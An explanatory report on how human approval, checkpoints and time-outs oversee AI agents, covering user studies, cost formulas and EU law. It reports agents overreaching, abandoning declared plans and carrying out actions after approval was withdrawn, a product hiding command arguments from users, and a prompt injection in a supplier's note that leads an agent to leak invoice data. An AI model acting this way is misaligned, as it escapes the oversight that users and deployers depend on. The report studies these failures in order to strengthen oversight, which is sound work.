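When an agent has access to private data or credentials, the damage often comes later. Reading a bank statement changes nothing, but the agent might then send the contents to a stranger. A deployer can sometimes let the agent read without approval and require approval for sending. A password is more dangerous because, for as long as it works, it lets the agent do anything the account can do. IMDA suggests letting the user take over when a password or key has to be typed in.

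A rule on tool calls can't distinguish an action the user clearly requested from one the agent inferred from a vague request. Deleting 40 emails is right if the user asked for it but wrong if the user only wrote "sort out my inbox". Shavit and colleagues suggest training or prompting agents to ask for clarification, especially when the answer may change what the agent does. They add that too many questions make an agent harder to use and can raise privacy problems.

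### How current products draw the line

Coding agents differ in which actions need approval. Tencent's CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts actions by type. It reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, run commands or make network requests. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent. CodeBuddy may ask again if a later command looks riskier. For example, a developer who has approved a command that fetches a web page may be asked again if a similar command also writes an unexpected file.

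Tencent's CodeBuddy asks for approval before editing project files, while OpenAI's Codex, in its workspace-write mode, and Anthropic's coding agent do not. Tencent's approach makes more sense for a project without a version history, and users and organisations can relax the setting for low-risk projects.

An agent that works in a web browser has no project folder within which its actions can be treated as safe. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

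One approval can also cover many actions. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the human resources director authorises each month's run beforehand, specifying which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Hardware then blocks anything outside these terms. But the authorisation wouldn't stop a wrong salary if the total stayed under the ceiling.

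Designs also differ in how they treat an action that no rule covers. In the approval gate that Huang and Zhou describe, software first looks for a rule that forbids the action, then for one that allows it, and asks a person if it finds neither. Progent, the rule system for tool calls, blocks any action that no rule allows. Asking a person means a legitimate action can still go ahead when the rules are incomplete, but it produces more approval requests. IMDA recommends refusing by default if an action is new and has no approval policy, or if the supervisor is unreachable.

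Developers can also train the model to be cautious. Shavit and colleagues propose default assumptions, such as that users would rather not spend money, and suggest that agents choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. Users can usually override these defaults. Such training reduces the number of bad requests that people have to review, but it doesn't remove the need for their approval.

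### What happens when users write the rules

Many products let users choose which actions need approval. In August 2026, Yan tested how well this choice protects users in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to planning a trip.

The user's stated goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to phone the airport, buy $12 travel insurance, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, post publicly that the user was travelling, buy a $25 lounge pass and read private messages.

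Yan compared three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** Participants allowed or denied all 18.
- **An AI reviewer.** A model judged the actions before the study. It let eight through and referred ten to the participants, including all seven overreach actions.
- **User-written rules.** Participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

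| | Approval of every action | AI reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

User-written rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

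Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most rules left the decision until an action came up. Under the "ask" rules, participants had to decide on 199 overreach actions and approved 133. The "allow" rules let through only 15 more.

For the private-information category, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages. Both actions in this category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work, though participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rule.

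The high approval rate under user-written rules is partly misleading because it excludes participants who chose "never" and so received no request. But this exclusion can't explain all of the difference. Among all participants, the assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 who wrote rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve every action (35%). The study can't show why, but perhaps a request seems less alarming to someone who asked to receive it.

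People's sense of control did not reflect how well they were protected. Those who wrote rules felt about as much in control as the other participants, although more of their assistant's unwanted actions went unstopped. The rules reduced the number of approval requests, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. That initial effort would matter less over weeks of use.

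Rules about consequences also need software that identifies what each tool does. Yan built this software but did not use it in the experiment, where a researcher had checked every category. It uses a Claude model to classify each tool from its name, description and input format, including whether the tool spends money or deletes something. On 100 tools that were new to it, many of them deliberately difficult, the model got the main type of action right for 90%, but the complete set of labels right for only 69%.

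These errors weaken the rules. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The software gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels from one run to the next. It also classifies each tool, not each call, so it can't distinguish deleting a duplicate from deleting the only copy of a contract. Yan concludes that the software is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Yan did not test it against tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

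The experiment was short, at about 11 minutes, and involved no real money or messages. Its four categories were coarse. One spending rule covered both the ride participants needed and the lounge pass they hadn't asked for, which gave them a good reason to choose "ask". The three designs also differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of users writing the rules. Yan recruited some members of the user-written rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

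Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow further messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. This would replace some "ask" rules with standing decisions about what to allow. The protection from the remaining "ask" rules depends on how many bad actions people refuse when asked, so a deployer should consider that number when deciding where to ask.

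### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops), and *c* the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. This is the average over many such actions. With review, the deployer pays *c* every time and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is the cheaper choice if

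*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents.

Suppose that 0.5% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong, that a wrong payment loses the average invoice amount of €2,000, and that a review takes a clerk three minutes, which costs €2. If the clerk catches 60% of wrong payments, about the share of overreach that Yan's participants blocked when they approved every action, each review prevents an average loss of

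0.005 × 0.6 × €2,000 = €6.

This is three times the cost of the review, so the review is worthwhile. If an inattentive clerk catches only 13.6%, the review prevents €1.36 in losses, which is less than it costs.

The formula also gives the smallest loss for which review is worthwhile, which is *c* / (*p* × *d*). If a wrong payment loses its full amount, this is the payment size above which the agent should ask:

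| Share of payments that are wrong | Threshold if the clerk catches 60% | Threshold if the clerk catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | €133 | €588 |
| 0.5% | €667 | €2,941 |
| 0.1% | €3,333 | €14,706 |

If tests show that an agent makes a fifth as many mistakes, its approval threshold can be five times as high. A cautious deployer would set the threshold using the upper bound on the error rate from its tests, not its best guess. With an attentive clerk, the threshold is €333 after 300 runs without a mistake, when the bound is about 1%, and €3,333 after 3,000 such runs, when the bound is 0.1%.

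Estimates of the error rate and the loss should account for the agent's limits. The invoice agent can pay only suppliers the department knows, and some of them will refund a mistaken payment. If the department recovers half the money on average, the approval threshold doubles.

Most criteria for requiring approval are rough estimates of the chance of an error or the loss it would cause. If an action is irreversible, the loss is larger because nobody can recover it. A vague request or atypical behaviour makes an error more likely. For example, if one in ten payments far above a supplier's usual range is wrong, the threshold for checking those payments falls to €33, so the clerk should check practically all of them.

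The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but the rate may fall as the number of requests rises. Suppose 200 of the month's 1,000 invoices average €7,000 and the other 800 average €750. If the clerk reviews only the 200 large ones and catches 60% of the errors, the department saves €4,200 for €400 of work. If the clerk reviews all 1,000 and still catches 60%, the department saves €6,000 for €2,000 of work, a net improvement of only €200. If the extra requests reduce the catch rate to 13.6%, the department saves only €1,360 and loses money overall. Requiring approval for small payments therefore brings little benefit and risks making the checks on large ones worse.

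### The cost of wrong refusals

Reviewers also stop actions that were right. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of correct actions that the reviewer refuses, and *k* the cost of each such refusal. Review is now worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *k*.

In Yan's study, participants who had to review every action refused about 6% of those the task required. If a clerk wrongly refuses payments at the same rate, and sorting out each one takes 15 minutes, or €10, these refusals add about €0.60 to the average cost of a review. This raises the threshold from €667 to about €860 with an attentive clerk, and from €2,941 to about €3,800 with an inattentive one.

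Wrong refusals can cost more than the time spent reviewing. If a supplier stops deliveries when a payment is late, and this costs the department €200 on average, wrong refusals add almost €12 to the average cost of a review. Checking a €2,000 invoice would then cost nearly €14 to prevent an average loss of €6. The department could keep the review and avoid most of the cost of wrong refusals by requiring the clerk to ask a colleague before refusing a payment.

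### Losses too large for an average

Expected cost is a poor guide when a single mistake could ruin the organisation. Suppose an agent without a spending cap has a one-in-a-million chance, on each payment, of emptying a €5 million account and bankrupting the company. The expected loss is €5 per payment. A review that catches 60% of these mistakes reduces the expected loss by €3, so under the formula a review is worth doing if it costs €2, but the agent should act alone if a review costs €4.

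Neither answer is satisfactory. At 1,000 payments a month, the chance of bankruptcy at least once in ten years is about 11% without review and still almost 5% with it. In an average, a small chance of bankruptcy counts the same as a €5 fee, but a company can keep operating after paying the fee every time, which it can't do after going bankrupt.

The deployer also can't know that the chance is one in a million. Even 3,000 test runs without a failure only show that it is probably below one in a thousand, and at one in a thousand the expected loss would be €5,000 instead of €5. Test results are even weaker evidence about the risk from attacks.

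A cap, such as the invoice agent's limits per payment and per day, avoids the problem because it doesn't require estimating the probability. If an action can't sensibly be capped, such as changing a supplier's bank details, the deployer can forbid it. The cost formula is then useful for choosing among the remaining actions, whose worst outcomes the organisation can survive.

### Approvals that are always required

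Under the cost formula, an action no longer needs approval once the agent is accurate enough. Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of instead having a fixed list of actions that always need approval.

One argument for a fixed list is that the cost formula includes only the deployer's losses. When an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant suffers most of the harm, and the employer may never notice. An employer that considered only its own losses would review too few of the agent's decisions. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection.

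Requiring a person's approval can also serve purposes other than catching mistakes. Shavit and colleagues mention assigning liability and preserving human dignity. These purposes remain just as important when the agent gets more accurate.

The argument for requiring approval of contracts is that a person may be bound by terms nobody has read. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, two automated systems can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The price can also understate the commitment, since a cheap subscription may renew for years.

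The main argument against fixed lists is that legal categories are far too broad. Buying a train ticket forms a contract, so requiring approval for every contract would make an agent nearly useless for shopping, and its user would get used to clicking "yes" without reading. Fixed amounts for a "large payment" have a similar problem, because a €20,000 payment that is routine for one company would ruin another. A list can also miss new dangers, for example when a deployer adds a tool that the list's writers didn't anticipate.

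These objections are convincing for purchases and payments, where the deployer bears most of the loss and can set its own threshold. A fixed rule could require approval for contracts that last beyond a certain time, that have no upper limit on cost or that the user can't cancel. The objections are much weaker for decisions about people's rights. Better accuracy alone doesn't justify removing human approval from these decisions, because the people harmed by the remaining errors would have had no say in removing it.

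### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them, stop them, and disregard or reverse their output. The article does not require a person to approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, however, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

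These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July, after delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies that will check compliance. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, including those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

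Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, for example where a contract makes the decision necessary or the person has explicitly consented. Even under these two exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene. An employer whose agent rejects applicants on its own therefore needs a legal basis now, a year before the AI Act's duties begin.

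The European Commission wants to relax this ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Deployers have to follow the current law until these negotiations produce a new one.

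Payment law mainly concerns whether the account holder authorised a transfer. Under the second Payment Services Directive, banks must generally verify the payer in two independent ways when someone starts an electronic payment. Secure payment systems that only businesses can use may be exempt, so a company may be able to let an agent pay without a person confirming each transfer. The company should settle this with its bank before giving the agent a payment tool. Either way, the bank checks who is paying, and the company remains responsible for checking that the invoice is right.

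### Approval rules for the invoice agent

These laws are unlikely to require a clerk to approve each supplier invoice, so the finance department can mostly follow the cost formula. The agent reads invoices, extracts their details and matches them to orders without approval. Notices to suppliers go out with the payments they describe, so they don't need separate approval.

With an error rate of 0.5% and an attentive clerk, the threshold was about €860, which the department rounds to €900. Larger payments wait until a clerk approves them. Smaller ones stay in the overnight hold, where a clerk can cancel them but doesn't have to do anything. If the clerk is ill, a small payment still goes out the next morning, while a large one waits for a colleague.

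People may keep payments just below a fixed threshold to avoid approval. Someone could split a €4,000 invoice into five payments of €800, so the department also requires approval once the week's payments to one supplier exceed €900. It also requires approval for the first payment to any supplier and for amounts far outside a supplier's usual range, because errors are more likely in these cases.

The clerk also checks 50 randomly chosen small payments a month, at a cost of €100. These checks are too few to prevent many losses, but they show whether the department's assumed error rate still holds. If the clerk found no mistakes in a year's 600 checks, the department could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the small payments are wrong.

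## Deciding when to pause a long task for a check

Approval rules determine which actions must wait for a person. In a long task, someone may also need to check the work so far, even if no single step requires approval. For example, an agent booking a trip might enter the wrong dates and then choose flights, a hotel and restaurants for those dates.

If the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the user has to search the whole record to find it. Checking every step avoids this but may take as long as doing the work by hand. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time overall.

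They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end. Most followed the same four stages:

1. **Confirm:** compare the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent what it should have done.
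4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

### The expected time of a schedule

Suppose a task has N steps, the user has confirmed the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If every step takes the same time to check and redo, the expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = c + A × B(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × g + (j − m + 1) × r + B(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

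- c is the time for one confirmation, g the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and r the time to redo one step;
- A is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right;
- F(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m;
- B(j) is the expected remaining time from step j with the best choice of later checks, so B(N) = 0.

The first term covers the check. The second covers the case where the work is right and the agent continues. The sum covers the cases where the work is wrong. In each of these, the user inspects m − i steps, the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and the task resumes from step m − 1, the last step known to be right. The formula omits the time the user spends explaining the correction, because every mistake needs correcting under any schedule.

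B(j) depends only on later steps, so a program can find the best schedule by working backwards. From step N − 1, the only possible check is at the end. From step N − 2, the program compares a check after the next step with a check at the end, using the value it has just found for step N − 1. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the start. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the program needs to calculate only 136 values of T.

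### A two-step example

Let each confirmation, inspection and redo cost one unit, and let the agent get each step right 90% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the remaining cost is

T(1, 2) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + T(1, 2)), so T(1, 2) = 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33.

T(1, 2) appears on both sides because the agent may get the step wrong again after the correction. The program can now compare the two schedules from the start:

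- **Check both steps:** T(0, 1) = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + T(0, 1)), which gives 2.67.
- **Check only at the end:** T(0, 2) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + T(0, 2)) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), which gives 1.88.

The same calculation at 50% accuracy reverses the order:

| Accuracy per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |

These figures assume that the user keeps to the same schedule after a mistake. If the user can switch to the schedule with the lower figure, the higher figure falls to 2.59 at 90% accuracy and 8.25 at 50%, but it is still the higher of the two in both cases. The two schedules have the same figure at an accuracy of about 62%.

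Longer tasks follow the same pattern. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if accuracy is 70% or less, and a single check at the end if it is 99%. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable, the checks clustered around those four. A deployer who has tested each subtask separately already has the accuracies needed to calculate the schedule.

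Rough estimates may be good enough for scheduling checks. In simulations with equally reliable steps, the best of many random schedules took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule with the same number of checks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right number of checks.

### What the user study found

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

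Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The study probably overstates the average saving, because every task in the comparison contained a mistake. The researchers assumed accuracies of 87.5% to 93% per step, at which about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. Those accuracies also imply that the agent fails about two tasks in three. A more reliable agent needs fewer checks and gains less from them.

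The calculation also assumes that a check always reveals a mistake. In the first study, participants missed a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Some results also aren't clearly right or wrong, such as a hotel that costs slightly more but has better transport links.

The schedule also makes sense only if mistakes carry forward into later steps. A misread amount affects the payment of that invoice but not the next one, so the schedule applies within one invoice. A random sample is a better check across invoices.

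### Steps that nobody can redo

The most important assumption is that the agent can redo any step and lose only time. Suppose the second step in the example pays a supplier. At 90% accuracy, a single check at the end saves 0.79 units compared with checking both steps. But whenever the first step is wrong, the agent makes a wrong payment before anyone checks. This happens 0.11 times per task on average. If a wrong payment loses more than the equivalent of about seven units, checking only at the end no longer saves anything overall. If a unit is one minute of a clerk's time at €40 an hour, seven units are worth less than €5.

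The formula contains no such loss, so at any accuracy above 62% it puts the only check after the payment, however large the payment is. A check after each step would not be enough either, because the payment step can go wrong. If nobody can undo a harmful action, the check has to come before software carries out the agent's tool call. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

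A deployer can combine the two approaches by placing a compulsory check before each such action and using the formula only for the steps in between. In the invoice case, the agent can redo the reading, extraction and matching, so the compulsory check comes just before the payment. Because of the overnight hold, small payments can still be stopped until the next morning.

It can be hard to tell which steps are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An email sent to a supplier fails the third requirement even if the agent can delete its own copy.

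An agent's changes can also become harder to undo over time. In some of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, another person edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Checks should therefore come before other people start building on the agent's work.

Careful reviewers can also disagree about what is reversible. When one of the researchers rated 148 tools with suggestions from an AI, only 75 ratings matched the project's draft list, and 67 were more cautious. A deployer who is unsure should treat the action as irreversible, especially since a survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found that almost no systems could undo outside effects such as payments.

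### Approving a plan instead of each action

The user can also check before the work begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent examines the project and proposes a plan, which the user can approve or refine. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions.

People probably read plans more carefully than single actions, which they often approve out of habit. But how often people reject something doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. Most single actions are harmless, so users should approve most of them, and someone may reject a sound plan simply because they prefer another approach. A plan is still a good place to intervene, because correcting a misunderstanding at that point takes almost no effort.

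A convincing plan does not mean the task will succeed. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade plans for simulated household tasks. The grades had almost no relation to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18.

Agents also often depart from their plans. In the same study, three mid-sized open models wrote plans and received them as context, but no software made them follow the plans. On three of the four benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs carried out the planned steps in order. The models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, the share was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps and 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven.

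These percentages are rough, because human annotators often disagreed about whether a run had followed its plan. Larger models may also do better, and departing from a bad plan can be sensible. But a user who approves a plan can't assume the agent will take only the steps in it. Software that carries out the plan step by step, as CaMeL's interpreter does, keeps the agent to the plan but makes it less flexible.

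Even an agent that follows its plan has to fill in details the user never saw, such as the amounts in a plan to "pay the approved invoices". *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found this problem with approvals of single actions in 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover. For example, Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script that the user had allowed OpenClaw to run. A plan is usually less specific than a command, so it leaves more room for both problems.

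Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do when someone withdraws an approval, or the facts behind it change, during a task. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, but two weaker models still did so in 10 and 15 runs. In many of the runs without notice, the agent had no way to discover the change, so a better model would not have solved the problem.

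Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action check the approval when it acts. Each approval covers one exact action, works once and expires. In the invoice case, the approval would specify the supplier, order, amount and currency, and the payment software would reject the payment if any of these differed or the order had changed since the clerk's approval.

Approving a plan can't replace checks on later actions. According to a copy of Claude Code's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, a user who approves a plan also chooses whether to have an automated check review the actions that follow, let the agent edit files freely, or review each edit personally.

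### Time-outs

A check is a review of the agent's work, while a time-out ends the agent's permission to continue. Shavit and colleagues proposed time-outs that last until a person has reviewed the agent. These are meant to prevent accidents when an agent runs for longer than anyone intended.

Some recent designs give every permission an expiry date. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), long tasks continue through recorded renewals, and an agent can't pass on a permission that outlasts its own. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a long-term authorisation that software uses to issue a short-lived permission for each cycle of work, but that can't be used to act directly.

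Short-lived permissions limit how long an attacker can use them. But if software renews them automatically, nobody looks at the work, so they don't provide the review that Shavit and colleagues wanted.

No single interval between checks suits every task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests to renew permissions tire people and lead them to grant broad, lasting approvals, while infrequent requests leave outdated permissions in force. A sample configuration for a purchasing agent in BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* sets a limit of £2,000, requires a person's approval above £500 and expires after 24 hours.

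Clock time can be a poor guide to when to pause, because a fast agent may take hundreds of actions in a few minutes. A time-limited permission may also outlast its task or expire halfway through. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives an example that limits a run to three minutes, 40 calls to the AI model or one dollar, whichever comes first. In the paper's design, the agent can also request a review when it is uncertain, and the software that coordinates the agents can start one if costs build up or behaviour looks unusual.

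The finance department could let the invoice agent's authority expire at the end of each working day and have a clerk renew it the next morning after reviewing the held payments. Payments too small to need approval total about €29,000 a day, so if the authority never expired and the clerk were away for a week, about €143,000 could leave the account unseen. If it expired daily, the payments already on hold would still go out, but the agent would start no new ones until a colleague renewed its authority. The agent should finish its current invoice before stopping, so that no supplier receives a payment without the notice that explains it.

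## Making human approval catch mistakes

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses harmful requests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. In August, it put the figure at 97%.

### What an approval rate reveals

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, since most requests are harmless. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, with *d* again the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The approval rate is then

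(1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*) + *h* × (1 − *d*).

If one request in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses every harmful request and no others approves 99.5% of requests, while one who clicks "yes" to everything approves 100%. A few refusals by users who have changed their minds would hide that difference of half a percentage point.

How users avoid approval requests is better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through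 automatically, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so actual practice is probably less careful than the figures suggest.

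Interviewees also said they approved requests because they were in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Offering a standing rule after several approvals is therefore a problem, because the user may have read none of the requests.

### An experiment with one planted command

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous requests, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

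The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5%. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

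There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies elsewhere. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. They were paid to take part, and some may have wanted to finish quickly. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced that the automated reviewer would become the default. The drop after 50 requests may partly reflect who those testers were, since people who click faster get through more requests. The experiment also measured only responses to dangerous commands, so it can't show how many harmless requests each side would have refused.

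But the planted commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtle ones more often. Even if careful staff caught four times as many of the planted commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

Yan's participants caught mistakes about four times as often as Anthropic's testers, blocking 59.6% of overreach when they had to approve every action. But approving was their whole task and they saw only 18 requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were also trying to get code written. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that part of the problem is that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe.

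The finance department can separate the two roles. About 200 payments a month exceed its €900 threshold, or roughly ten per working day. A clerk who reviews those ten in one sitting, with nothing else to do, is more like Yan's participants than like a programmer who has just answered 50 requests.

### Checking without finding the mistake

Attentive people can still miss mistakes if they check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

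In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. But in 23 cases they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined risks specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, the participant didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

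One task shows how specific a check has to be to catch a mistake. The code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. It still gave the right answer in a test with a cancelled charge, but a test with a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, revealed the mistake.

Reviewers' confidence barely helps identify the cases they got wrong. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a hidden defect. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

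A clearer screen can make reviewers' confidence more misleading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each person used both a standard record of the agent's steps and a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

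The new screen reduced the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest a plausible cause for the higher confidence. The screen put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. An approval screen should therefore not present the agent's assessment of its own work as a check.

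### Harm that the request does not show

Even an expert who reads every word of an approval request may be unable to see the harm. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

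An agent may use a permitted tool to send a file with an ordinary name to an approved auditor, yet the action is forbidden only because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, the request itself contains the evidence. A person who sees only the latest request cannot detect a cumulative violation, and neither can rules that check one tool call at a time.

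The researchers compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, and in half of them the right answer was to refuse. Each screen gave more help than the one before:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Questions about the situation answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
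| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

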